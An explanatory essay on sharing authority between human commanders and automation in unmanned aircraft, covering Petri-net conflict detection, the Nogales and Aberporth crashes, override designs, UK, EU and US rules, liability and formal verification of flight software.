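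In *Authority management in human-robot systems*, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais look for authority conflicts, which occur when a person and a machine try to use a resource they can both control, such as an engine or a flight path, in incompatible ways. For example, a commander has an authority conflict with the aircraft if he or she sends a left turn while the software is turning right to avoid traffic. Disagreement alone is not enough, so there is no authority conflict when a commander would have preferred a southern detour but approves the aircraft's northern one.

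### Finding a conflict with a Petri net

Before an aircraft flies, designers can search for such conflicts by drawing a Petri net. Places in the net stand for possible states, and transitions stand for events. A token in a place marks the current state. A transition can fire only if every place leading into it holds a token. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places the transition leads to.

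Suppose a landing has three states: approaching, climbing away and landed. The designer draws these states twice, once for what the aircraft is doing and once for what the commander believes it is doing. A token in each drawing marks the current state, and both tokens start in "approaching".

| Transition | Aircraft must be | Commander must believe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Approaching | Approaching | Both tokens move to "landed" |
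| Abandon the landing, with an alert | Approaching | Approaching | Both tokens move to "climbing away" |
| Abandon the landing, with no alert | Approaching | Anything | Only the aircraft's token moves to "climbing away" |
| Begin another approach | Climbing away | Climbing away | Both tokens move to "approaching" |

If the aircraft abandons the landing without an alert, its token is in "climbing away" while the commander's is still in "approaching". No transition in the table can then fire, and this deadlock reveals the conflict. In reality, the aircraft keeps climbing while the commander treats it as about to land. The designer can remove the deadlock by adding a late alert that moves the commander's token to "climbing away", but this works in practice only if the commander notices the alert.

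In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais modelled two real cases in this way. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (2014), they then designed an autopilot, searched its Petri net for deadlocks and found three conflicts. They tested all three in a flight simulator with ten general aviation pilots. Eight pilots did not notice the first conflict, which led to a potentially dangerous situation. This is good evidence that the method can find real problems, but it finds only conflicts between states the designer thought to include.

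During a flight, software can compare the commander's actions with the procedure, but it cannot observe what the commander believes. In *GHOST*, Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron proposed using flight data to reconstruct what a pilot has done, checking it against what matters for the mission, and then choosing a countermeasure. An ordinary alarm may not be enough. In an experiment reported in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012), an authority conflict made operators persist with what they were doing and narrow their attention to it. An alert should therefore probably appear in the part of the screen where the commander is already looking.

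### Nogales: one lever with two functions

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a Predator B unmanned aircraft was patrolling the US border for Customs and Border Protection. Its ground station in Arizona had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Brief of Accident* (2007), the function of a lever on each console depended on which console was flying the aircraft. The lever's middle position shut off the engine's fuel at the pilot's console but locked the camera's iris at the camera console, where the lever usually stayed in the middle.

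The pilot's console froze, so the pilot moved to the camera console and transferred control to it. The checklist called for matching the levers first and for having a pilot in each seat, but the pilot was in a hurry and did neither.

| Time after the transfer | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 second | The lever is in the "stop" position |
| 4 seconds | An engine-out warning appears on the lower display |
| 18 seconds | The camera picture disappears |
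| 51 seconds | A speed warning appears, and the nose pitches up and then down |
| 74 seconds | The aircraft begins a left turn |
| 126 seconds | The ground station loses all data and video |

The console displayed the right warning almost immediately. But the audible alarm used the same tone for every fault, and the technician in the ground station thought it meant the satellite link had failed. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why.

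The pilot and the technician then switched off the ground transmitter to start the lost-link plan, in which the aircraft would climb to 15,000 feet and fly a stored route on its own. Without engine power, it could not climb and descended below the ground antenna's line of sight, so when an instructor arrived and noticed the lever, nobody could send the correction. The aircraft had also shut down its backup satellite link to save its battery, and its automatic ignition did not work without that link. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

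Everyone involved wanted the engine to keep running. The conflict arose because the lever did not do what the pilot believed it did, a mismatch much like the one caused by the unannounced change in the Petri net. Moving the lever forward during those two minutes might have saved the aircraft, because the engine could normally restart itself in flight with the lever in that position. Giving the software more authority made this correction impossible.

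The NTSB blamed the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. The agency's approval for this pilot required an instructor to be in the ground station. The NTSB also cited poor maintenance, weak oversight and repeated console failures; the log recorded 16 in less than five months. The pilot had flown this type for only 27 hours, and most of their other unmanned flying was on an earlier Predator whose console had no such lever to match.

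The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) recommended changing the system so that nobody could shut down the engine inadvertently, and ranking warnings by urgency. A ground station could also compare the two sets of controls and block a transfer until their settings match. This would be more reliable than expecting a pilot with a frozen screen to remember to set the lever correctly.

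### Aberporth: cutting the engine during a go-around

On 13 June 2018, a British Army Watchkeeper, WK050, crashed while landing automatically at West Wales Airport near Aberporth. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released a redacted report on the accident after a freedom-of-information request. According to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*, the aircraft landed too far along the runway and its computer failed to register the landing. Near the end of the runway, the aircraft abandoned the landing, increased power and climbed. The pilot cut the engine when the aircraft was 12 metres above the ground. It glided over a road and hit a tree near a school.

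According to the report, as quoted in *Pilot error brought down the Armies Watchkeeper*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, the aircraft would have completed its go-around if the crew had taken no action, and they could then have ordered another approach. Forces News writes the opposite, that the aircraft would have completed the go-around if the crew had taken control.

These accounts do not describe the crew's displays, so it is unclear whether the pilot knew that a go-around had begun. Another Watchkeeper's crash at the same airport shows how misleading the displays could be. In turbulence, that aircraft's computer wrongly registered a touchdown and lowered the nose while the aircraft was still in the air. According to FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed*, the landing system indicated to the crew that the aircraft had landed. They learned of the crash from a call on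 the control tower's frequency.

After two further crashes in 2017, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, the UK's military safety regulator, criticised the manufacturer and the ministry for giving Watchkeeper's crews "a disproportionate level of complexity", Janes reported. That criticism makes it hard to blame the pilot alone for the engine cut at Aberporth, even though the aircraft's own plan was better.

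### Taking over after a long watch

Monitoring an aircraft for a long time makes it harder to take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people an expert system to help with navigation decisions and then made it fail. People with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide for themselves. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause of this poorer grasp was probably the change from working out decisions to receiving them. A complete display may therefore not be enough to prepare a commander to take over, since the commander can have all the relevant facts on the screen without having used them.

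The experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled support the same conclusion. The cargo flight's storm software selects actions, which makes it the riskier kind of automation.

Reported takeover times can understate the problem. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) describes a simulation in which participants took control about one second after an alarm. But they had practised, they knew that an alarm was coming during the three-minute run, and the alarm told them exactly what to do. They therefore needed only about as long as it takes to press a button, whereas at Nogales two minutes were not enough to work out what had gone wrong.

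People take over control much better when they are already prepared to. A Royal Navy Peregrine, a 200-kilogram unmanned helicopter, was hovering automatically 60 feet above the Gulf of Oman when a computer error sent it towards the water. The Royal Navy's *Naval aviator recognised for cat-like reactions to save £2.5m drone helicopter* (2026) reports that its operators were in position to land it manually. According to UK Defence Journal's *Royal Navy Peregrine drone saved from crashing*, one of them took manual control and stopped it one or two feet above the sea. An operator who had been monitoring cruising flight for three hours would probably have lost the aircraft.

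### When to hand over a damaged aircraft

Many autopilots disengage when a fault exceeds their abilities, which may return control to the pilot at the worst moment. Eraslan and colleagues tested whether an earlier warning would help. They used the "capacity for manoeuvre", the share of a control's range that remains unused:

c = 1 − |u|/u_max

Here u is the current control input and u_max is its limit. If an elevator can move 25 degrees and has already moved 20, c is 0.2. When c reaches zero, the control can move no further in that direction.

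Fifteen people, including one pilot, watched an autopilot follow a moving line on a screen. After a fault changed how the simulated aircraft responded, an alarm signaled them to take over with a joystick. In one condition, the alarm sounded 1.1 seconds after the fault, when the remaining capacity began to change unusually fast.

| Who had control after the fault | Average tracking error | Jump in error around the fault |
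|---|---|---|
| Autopilot throughout | 478 | – |
| Person, alarm after 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |
| Person, alarm at once | 354 | 82 |
| Person, alarm after 1.1 seconds | 348 | 26 |

The jump in tracking error is the error over the ten seconds after the fault minus that over the ten seconds before it. A late alarm produced a clearly larger jump. The difference in tracking error between the two early alarms is too small to mean much. With a milder fault and only three participants, the jump was about the same whenever the alarm sounded. The experiment supports warning the pilot before the autopilot runs out of control, but it does not show that waiting a second is better than warning at once.

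### Letting the autopilot adapt

Manual control is a poor way to handle a fault on an unmanned aircraft with a slow link. Eraslan and colleagues' other design keeps the autopilot flying while the pilot supervises. The pilot judges how serious the fault is and adjusts a setting, μ, that determines how much performance the autopilot should give up. A higher μ keeps the controls further from their limits but lets the aircraft stray further from its commanded path. The pilot can also send an estimate of how much control power remains, so the autopilot can recalculate how hard to move the controls.

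Ten people from the earlier experiment tried this with a simulated F-16. Two faults reduced the effectiveness of its controls to 20% and then 15% of normal. Participants used a lever to set μ between 1 and 20 while watching the remaining capacity, the flight path and the loss of performance.

| Arrangement | Increase in height error after the first fault | Increase in speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Person sets μ, and the autopilot receives a severity estimate | 0.0036 | 0.0135 |
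| Person sets μ, without an estimate | 0.0051 | 0.0152 |
| Autopilot alone, with μ fixed at 50 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

With the person's help, height error increased about 1/28 as much as with the fixed setting. Two other autopilots did even worse, but they are a poor comparison because their height errors were already thousands of times larger before the fault.

These results are less impressive as evidence of human judgement. Participants did not have to diagnose anything, because a coloured line and a sound indicated how severe each fault was and the computer supplied the severity estimate, with a deliberate error of 0.2. The fixed μ of 50 was also far outside the range participants could choose from, and an autopilot with μ fixed at 10 might have done nearly as well. Eraslan and colleagues describe the work as a first step and call for larger trials with experienced pilots and better simulators.

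The division of work still seems right for the cargo aircraft. If ice made its elevator less effective, the commander could instruct the software, even over a slow link, to allow for reduced control, turn more gently and divert to a longer runway.

### Four ways to design an override

The table compares four kinds of override using an order like the one at Aberporth, to stop the engine during a go-around.

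| Override | What happens to the order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Always available | The engine stops at once | A mistaken order takes effect as quickly as a correct one |
| Available within safe limits | The software blocks the order at a height where stopping the engine would cause a crash | The software may have the wrong height |
| Available after confirmation | The screen shows "Aircraft climbing at 12 metres. Stop engine?" | Answering takes time, and people may confirm out of habit |
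| High-level commands only | The commander can order a climb, a hold or a landing, but has no engine control | The commander cannot bypass a fault in the software that carries out these orders |

The Peregrine's rescue is the best argument for an override that is always available, because its operator had no time to answer a question and the software was at fault. But the override must also work when the rest of the system has failed. In 2019, operators lost control of a 95-kilogram drone during a demonstration at Goodwood, in southern England. Silicon UK's *Drone ‘Entered Gatwick Airspace’ After Losing Control* reports that its kill switch failed and it climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land. It crashed about 40 metres from a group of houses. An emergency stop should have its own radio link and power supply, and crews should test it before each flight.

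Limits are useful for orders that are safe in one place and dangerous in another, such as an order to end a flight. In December 2025 an experimental aircraft over Salisbury Plain left its permitted area after a navigation fault. According to *Experimental Drone Variant 4J, UAS registration N/A*, a UK accident report, the operator ended the flight only after confirming that the aircraft was over a safe area. The operator later added an alert for faulty position data. Without reliable position data, this kind of check could allow a crash in the wrong place.

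High-level commands are safer when the commander is mistaken about what the aircraft is doing. An order to climb away does no harm if the aircraft is already climbing, but an order to stop the engine is safe on the runway and disastrous just above it. The Predator B's backup satellite link used somewhat similar high-level commands, letting the pilot control the aircraft only through the autopilot's settings for height, speed and heading. Such commands are probably best for routine use, with a separate emergency control in case the software fails.

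Designers can also blend two commands instead of choosing between them. Tabassum and Bai describe a blending factor, α, that sets how much authority each party has. If α is the commander's share, the aircraft follows α times the commander's command plus (1 − α) times the software's. Blending can smooth a gradual handover, but it works badly when the two parties have incompatible plans. If there is an obstacle ahead and the commander orders a 30-degree turn to the left while the software commands 30 degrees to the right, an equal blend sends the aircraft straight at the obstacle.

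### Whether the aircraft may refuse

If an aircraft replies "unable" to a controller, its commander can still explain or reverse that reply, but if it rejects an order from its commander, nobody may be able to correct it.

The Nogales accident is the strongest case for letting the aircraft refuse a command. It was flying normally, nobody had reported a fire, and the command to shut off its fuel came within a second of a change of console. Software could have detected that the command was almost certainly a mistake and kept the engine running while it asked the pilot. At Aberporth, too, a delay of a few seconds in carrying out the pilot's engine command would have saved the aircraft. The software often has more recent information than the commander, and the stress of a frozen screen does not affect it.

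The argument against letting the software refuse orders is that people most need an override when the software is wrong, and it would use the same wrong information to decide whether to refuse. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) investigated a crash at Boscombe Down in 2015. According to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), the onboard logic had registered a touchdown at 325 feet. If software in that state could refuse orders that make no sense on the ground, it would reject an order to climb. The commander would then be responsible for a crash after trying to prevent it. A commander may also have good reason to stop an engine in flight, such as a fire or an aircraft heading for a crowd.

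A simple calculation shows how much these reasons should count. Let p be the probability that an order is mistaken, given that the software objects to it. Let M be the harm from obeying a mistaken order, and R the harm from refusing a correct one. Refusing does less expected harm only if pM > (1 − p)R, or

p > R/(M + R)

Suppose that obeying a mistaken order to cut the engine destroys the aircraft, a loss of 100, while refusing a correct one might let a burning aircraft reach a town, a loss of 300 (both values are invented). The software should then refuse only if it is more than 75% sure that the order is a mistake, as it could reasonably have been at Nogales.

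It is hard to justify letting the aircraft permanently refuse its commander's order, because nobody can list every good reason for an unusual order in advance. It would be better for the aircraft to delay the order, tell the commander why, and obey if the commander repeats it with a different, deliberate action rather than by moving the same lever again. The software should base its objection on at least two independent measurements, such as a radar height and a satellite position. If the measurements disagree, the aircraft should obey the commander.

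### The order to climb away

The cargo aircraft's commander is asking for something much less drastic. If there is no vehicle on the runway, climbing away wastes a few minutes and some fuel, a loss of perhaps 1. If there is a vehicle and the aircraft refuses to climb away, the loss might be 500 on the same scale. The software should therefore refuse only if the probability that the commander is mistaken is above 99.8%. A clear camera picture cannot justify that much confidence when the commander may have heard about the truck from somebody beside the runway.

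The aircraft should not ask for confirmation either. At 100 knots on a normal approach path, it descends almost 9 feet a second. Suppose the commander sees it at 200 feet in a picture that is one second old, takes five seconds to decide and send the order, and the order takes another second to arrive. The aircraft is then at about 140 feet. If asking for confirmation and getting an answer took five more seconds, it would be down to about 95 feet, with less height left for the engine to respond and the descent to stop.

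If the aircraft has fuel for only one approach, a needless climb could cause a crash. The ground station should show this fuel limit before the approach begins, while the commander still has time to ask the local pilots about the runway. Once the aircraft has landed and slowed too much to take off in the remaining runway, it should no longer follow an order to climb. It should brake as hard as it can and tell the commander that it cannot climb.

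After the software obeys the override, its goal is still to land, and its cameras still show an empty runway. If it turned back for another approach by itself, the same conflict would recur. The override therefore has to suspend the landing as well as change the flight path. The aircraft should report, "Climbing away as ordered. Cameras show a clear runway. Waiting for approval to land." The commander can then announce the go-around to the local pilots and ask whether any of them can see a truck.

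## Rules, responsibility and proof before flight

The cargo aircraft obeys the order to climb away because its designers gave the commander's orders priority. A regulator has to accept that choice before the first flight, and if there is an accident, a court may have to decide who is responsible.

### From a few seconds to six levels

In March 2015 the Civil Aviation Authority noted in CAP 722, its guidance on unmanned aircraft, that all civil aviation had assumed a competent person could take direct control "within a few seconds at any stage" and would have enough information to follow the situation continuously. It expected regulators to require the same of every UAS, however autonomous, for the foreseeable future.

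No UAS can fully meet this standard, because a lost link can remove the commander's control for minutes. The 2015 edition also allowed the aircraft to take control when link delay might leave the remote pilot no time to avoid a collision, provided that the pilot had authorised this beforehand.

The Civil Aviation Authority (2024) lists the April 2024 edition as current, and that edition's autonomy chapter no longer includes the few-seconds standard. Every UAS must still be under the command of a remote pilot. One remote pilot may be responsible for several aircraft if the applicant shows that the displays and procedures make this workable.

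The current edition adds six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 3 the software flies the aircraft and responds to events, while a person supervises and intervenes when safety requires it. At Level 4 the remote pilot no longer receives flight information, only reports on whether the operation is meeting its objectives. The Civil Aviation Authority still relies on a "fall back ready" human when a Level 4 system exceeds its safety thresholds, but someone who has not seen the aircraft's height or speed for an hour is unlikely to be ready to take over.

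Level 5 rules out human intervention, but the same edition defines a remote pilot as someone who can change the aircraft's course at any time. The two highest levels therefore look more like a forecast of the technology than a description of what an operator could get approved today.

Both editions require software to be deterministic, meaning that it always responds in the same way to the same data. This makes it hard to approve software that keeps learning in flight. The requirement is much less of an obstacle for a neural network whose training ended before take-off, since such a network can give the same answer every time it receives an identical picture. But a camera on a moving aircraft hardly ever takes two identical pictures, so determinism does not make the network's behaviour predictable.

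Under the British guidance, an autonomous UAS also has to comply with a valid air traffic control instruction as quickly as a crewed aircraft would, and controllers should not have to use the radio differently or apply different rules to it. In Hayashi and colleagues' simulation, a two-second voice delay led most controllers to change how they used the radio in heavy traffic, so an aircraft with that delay could fall short of the guidance even if it obeyed every instruction.

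### International and European rules

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty behind international air law, an aircraft flying without a pilot needs special authorisation from any other country it flies over. The Civil Aviation Authority explains that ICAO interprets "without a pilot" as "without a pilot on board", so the requirement applies to a UAS even if a commander on the ground controls it throughout the flight.

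ICAO's common standards for remotely piloted aircraft that fly internationally under instrument rules were due to apply from 26 November 2026, but Diotalevi reported that they had been postponed to November 2028. If that date still holds, a cargo operator whose route crosses a border will have to satisfy each country's own rules for almost two more years.

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal sets out how a manufacturer could show that an AI system is trustworthy, in line with the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. EASA would expect evidence about the training data, the finished model, how people work with the system, and the system's ethical effects. The agency's June 2026 draft extends this approach to Level 3 systems but does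 not give anyone permission to fly them.

### A US proposal without a pilot

On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), the rules would cover unmanned aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds, generally flying below 400 feet and no faster than 87 knots. They would not cover the cargo aircraft, which flies at 190 knots among airliners, but they show how the FAA might regulate people who supervise aircraft instead of flying them.

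The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions at companies with an operating certificate, which the FAA would require for higher-risk operations. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate. As quoted by DroneXL (2025), the FAA explained that the industry had come to rely on technology more than on human intervention, partly because nobody on board can take responsibility for the flight.

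The flight coordinator would send high-level commands through a simplified interface. Industry groups and many operators objected that this would effectively rule out manual control, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). They argued that it would remove a last safeguard and ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots.

The accidents and near-accidents described earlier support both sides. The Royal Navy's operator saved the Peregrine by flying it manually, while the pilot at Aberporth caused a crash by cutting the engine directly. The objection seems strongest when a trained pilot is watching one aircraft closely. A coordinator with no flying experience and 30 drones out of sight would probably save few of them by taking manual control.

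Part 108 was still not final in early December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that examines new regulations, had been reviewing the rule since 10 July. Congress set a deadline of 7 December. The rule had already missed an earlier deadline of 2 April, set by an executive order.

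In January the FAA reopened public comment on a proposal for how aircraft should make their positions known and who should give way. Some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their positions would have to give way to drones, making their pilots responsible for avoiding drones they may be unable to see. Ryan adds that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and unmanned aircraft.

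### Limits on aircraft per person

Current US rules bar anyone from acting as remote pilot in command of more than one small drone, meaning one that weighs less than 55 pounds, at the same time (section 107.35, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*). The FAA can waive this limit for an operator that shows it can fly several safely.

Part 108 would instead limit how many aircraft a company may have active at once. The table gives the limits for operators with a permit, the simpler form of approval.

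| Operation | Maximum active aircraft | Maximum weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 pounds |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 pounds |
| Agriculture | 10 | 1,320 pounds |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 pounds |

The limit on active drones does not depend on the number of staff, so a delivery company with 100 active drones might have one flight coordinator or twenty. The FAA would evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones case by case. This is sensible if exceptions cause most of the work, provided the FAA asks how many aircraft could need help at once.

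A US Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, but senior officials must review some kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use.

### Who answers when the machine decided

If the cargo aircraft autonomously turns away from the light aircraft, hits a radio mast and crashes into a house, the commander, the operator and the manufacturer may each have to answer for different decisions.

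The commander is responsible for conducting the flight. The regulator could suspend the commander's licence if he or she ignored a clear warning that the ground station gave a minute before the turn. But if the software turned the aircraft two seconds after the first alert, the commander could have done little differently.

The operator is responsible for how it organised the flight, including how many aircraft it gave the commander and how well it trained him or her. British guidance makes the operator responsible for the overall safety of the operation, even if the remote pilot is a contractor. An employer must also usually pay for harm an employee causes through carelessness at work.

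The manufacturer is liable for defects in the aircraft and its software, and for misleading instructions. A European Union directive adopted in 2024 explicitly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a victim has to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

To tell these cases apart, investigators need a record of what the software detected, when each alert reached the ground station and what the screen displayed. A recording of the flight path alone would show the turn but not whether the commander could have prevented it.

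If an unmanned aircraft damages a house, the homeowner should not have to wait for compensation until someone decides who was at fault. Under section 76 of the UK's Civil Aviation Act 1982, an aircraft's owner generally has to pay for damage on the ground without proof of negligence, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This works well for unmanned aircraft because it separates compensation from blame, though it does not determine whether the commander deserves to lose a licence.

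### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people may blame a failure on a human who had little control over the automation. In her account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Accounts of that crash focused on the pilots' errors, although the automation had shaped both their skills and what they knew about the aircraft's condition.

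Criminal responsibility for a crash involving an automated vehicle can fall unevenly. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had some control and was at fault. But the NTSB also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had done too little about complacency, problems that the company could have fixed and the driver could not.

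A UAS commander could be in a worse position than the driver in Tempe, who could have watched the road and braked. The commander may have to answer for a manoeuvre that the aircraft completed before its alert reached them over the link.

One option is to make the organisation responsible. DLA Piper describes Part 108 as a "corporate responsibility model", because the main responsibility for safety and compliance would rest with the operator rather than with individuals. The operator decides how many aircraft each coordinator watches, how long shifts last and which software to buy, so it has far more control over the risk than the coordinator does.

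This is a good way to decide whom the regulator should pursue, but it does not fully protect the coordinator. A company can pay a fine and still dismiss the person who was on duty. It may also know little more than the coordinator about why the manufacturer's software turned the aircraft.

Removing the pilot certificate also gives a coordinator less protection when a manager wants the drones to fly. A licensed pilot in command has legal authority to refuse an unsafe flight and can take the licence to another employer. A coordinator who has neither should therefore have an explicit right to stop a flight without punishment, as well as relief from blame for decisions he or she could not control.

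### Checking the software's decisions

Before the flight, a regulator also needs evidence that the software will follow the rules. Webster, Fisher, Cameron and Jump studied one way to provide this evidence in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). They treated the software as a replacement for the pilot and used model checking to check whether it would obey some of the rules that pilots must follow. A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach, whereas testing covers only some of them.

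The researchers first built a basic control system in PROMELA, a language for describing processes that run at the same time, and checked it with a program called SPIN. They then built a more advanced version as an agent, a program with beliefs, goals and plans. For example, when the agent believes another aircraft is approaching, it selects a plan to change course. A second checking program explored the agent's possible choices.

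The rules came from the UK's Rules of the Air. They included turning right when another aircraft approaches head-on, making turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and not taxiing without permission. In simplified notation, the head-on rule is

□(B(head-on) → ◇B(turning right))

The square means "always", the diamond means "eventually", and B means that the agent believes what is in the brackets. The formula means that whenever the agent believes traffic is approaching head-on, it will eventually believe that it is turning right.

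Webster and colleagues verified the models against the rules they had selected, both before and after they gave the agent more advanced autonomy. This is good evidence that the method can handle software that chooses between plans. But the formula is weaker than the rule a pilot follows, because "eventually" has no deadline. An aircraft that turned right ten minutes after the encounter would satisfy it. A useful version would require the turn within, say, five seconds.

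When a rule fails, the model checker outputs the sequence of events that broke it. For example, suppose a designer adds no exceptions to the rules about turning right and left, and the model includes only whether traffic is head-on, whether an aerodrome is near and whether a controller has allowed right turns. In one of the eight possible combinations, traffic is head-on near an aerodrome and the controller has not allowed right turns. One rule then requires the aircraft to turn right and the other forbids it, so the check fails whatever the software does.

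The designer would have to decide which rule takes priority, and avoiding the collision is the obvious choice. Ordinary testing might never reveal the conflict. If this combination occurs in one flight in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 simulated flights has only about a 10% chance of including it.

The same method can check how the cargo aircraft shares authority. A first attempt at a rule might be

□(leaves cleared route → commander has just approved)

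This fails when the aircraft avoids traffic by itself, and again when it loses its link and turns off its cleared route at BRAVO. The designer can add both cases as exceptions:

□(leaves cleared route → commander has just approved, or avoiding a collision, or following the loaded lost-link plan)

The formula now lists every situation in which the aircraft may leave its route without first getting permission, so a regulator can accept or reject each one.

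Models quickly become difficult to check as they grow. Twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion. Designers therefore simplify their models, and a proof about a simplified model may not hold for the real aircraft. In 2014 the same four researchers combined model checking with flight simulation, which can include details of an aircraft's motion that the model leaves out.

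### Looking for hazards at the ground station

Model checking can prove that the aircraft waits for approval, but not that the commander will make the right decision. Vierhauser, Al Islam and colleagues looked for such problems in small drone systems (*Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems*, 2021). They built hazard trees, which start with a danger such as a collision and break it down into possible causes. They marked the points where a person interacts with the system, listed what could go wrong there and added measures to prevent it.

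For a commander with several cargo aircraft, one branch might start with "an aircraft turns into traffic". A possible cause is that the commander sent the turn command to the wrong aircraft, because two call signs looked alike or an alert had changed which aircraft was selected. The designer could make the commander confirm the call sign before sending a turn command.

Vierhauser and colleagues checked how well their trees covered recent drone incidents, and asked six experts to apply the trees to new scenarios. The trees covered a wide range of situations and helped the experts think of hazards. The study shows that the method is useful, but six experts are too few to estimate how many hazards a typical design team would still miss.

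Analysts sometimes add probabilities to a hazard tree, which is risky where people are involved. In an invented example, a calm commander selects the wrong aircraft once in 1,000 commands and misses the error at the confirmation step 10% of the time. The commander is in a hurry for 5% of commands, and then selects the wrong aircraft once in 100 commands and misses the error half the time. Multiplying the average chances of the two mistakes gives one undetected error in about 5,700 commands. The true figure is one in 2,900, because hurrying makes both mistakes more likely at once. The pilot at Nogales was also in a hurry when he skipped the lever check and did without the second crew member who might have noticed the error.

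Ljungren and McLaughlin used a safety process to work out which tasks software must take over when a few people operate many drones, since manually controlling a whole fleet quickly becomes overwhelming. The work was part of a project that Anzen Unmanned carried out for the FAA. The company analysed the crew's tasks, used the analysis to set the number of aircraft per person, and planned simulations and flight tests. Doing the analysis first makes sense because it can identify the situations that are most important to test.

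### What real controllers add

Simulations with working controllers can reveal behaviour that models and hazard trees leave out. The experiments described earlier showed two examples that a designer might not expect: busy controllers ignoring an unmanned aircraft because its replies were slow, and missing the small "T" that announced its new route.

But these simulations are far too small to prove that a serious event is rare. In Thompson and colleagues' study, controllers dealt with 130 lost links, and the aircraft that had lost its link never came too close to another. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate of such losses of separation could be as high as 2.3% of lost links, or about one in 43, at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, or 15,000 hours of controllers' time. The evidence is weaker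 still because the same ten controllers worked all the runs and may have improved with practice.

### Learned components

None of these methods can show that a learned component, such as a neural network meant to detect trucks on a runway, will recognise what it needs to. A model checker might prove that the software always abandons the landing when it has registered the runway as blocked. But if the network classifies a grey truck as part of the runway, the software doesn't register the blockage and the aircraft lands on the truck, even though the proof is correct.

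Some properties of neural networks can be proved mathematically. Katz, Barrett and colleagues, in *Reluplex* (2017), examined 45 small networks designed to replace the large tables of numbers in an early version of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder was close, directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. They also found a counterexample to another property.

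The proofs worked because each network had only 300 artificial neurons and received five numbers with clear meanings, such as the intruder's distance and speed. Such numbers make it easy to define "close and directly ahead". A runway camera might supply a million pixels, and nobody can write a formula that covers every picture of a truck in rain, glare and shadow. Without that formula, the checker has no exact statement to prove, even on a larger computer.

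In a hazard analysis, analysts can list "camera misses a vehicle" as a cause and recommend a second sensor, but they cannot predict which vehicles the network will miss. Simulation can measure how often the network misses vehicles in the pictures that the testers chose or generated. If those pictures contain no fire engines, a perfect score is little evidence that the network will detect one. EASA's approach of examining the training data should reduce this problem, but examiners can only look for gaps that somebody has thought of.

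Designers can also put conventional software around the network to limit what it may do. This software might block a landing unless a radar also shows that the runway is clear, and a model checker can verify that rule exactly. The protection then depends on the radar detecting what the camera misses. On the cargo flight, a local pilot who can see the runway provides a similar check, but only if the commander has time to pass the pilot's warning to the aircraft and the aircraft obeys.
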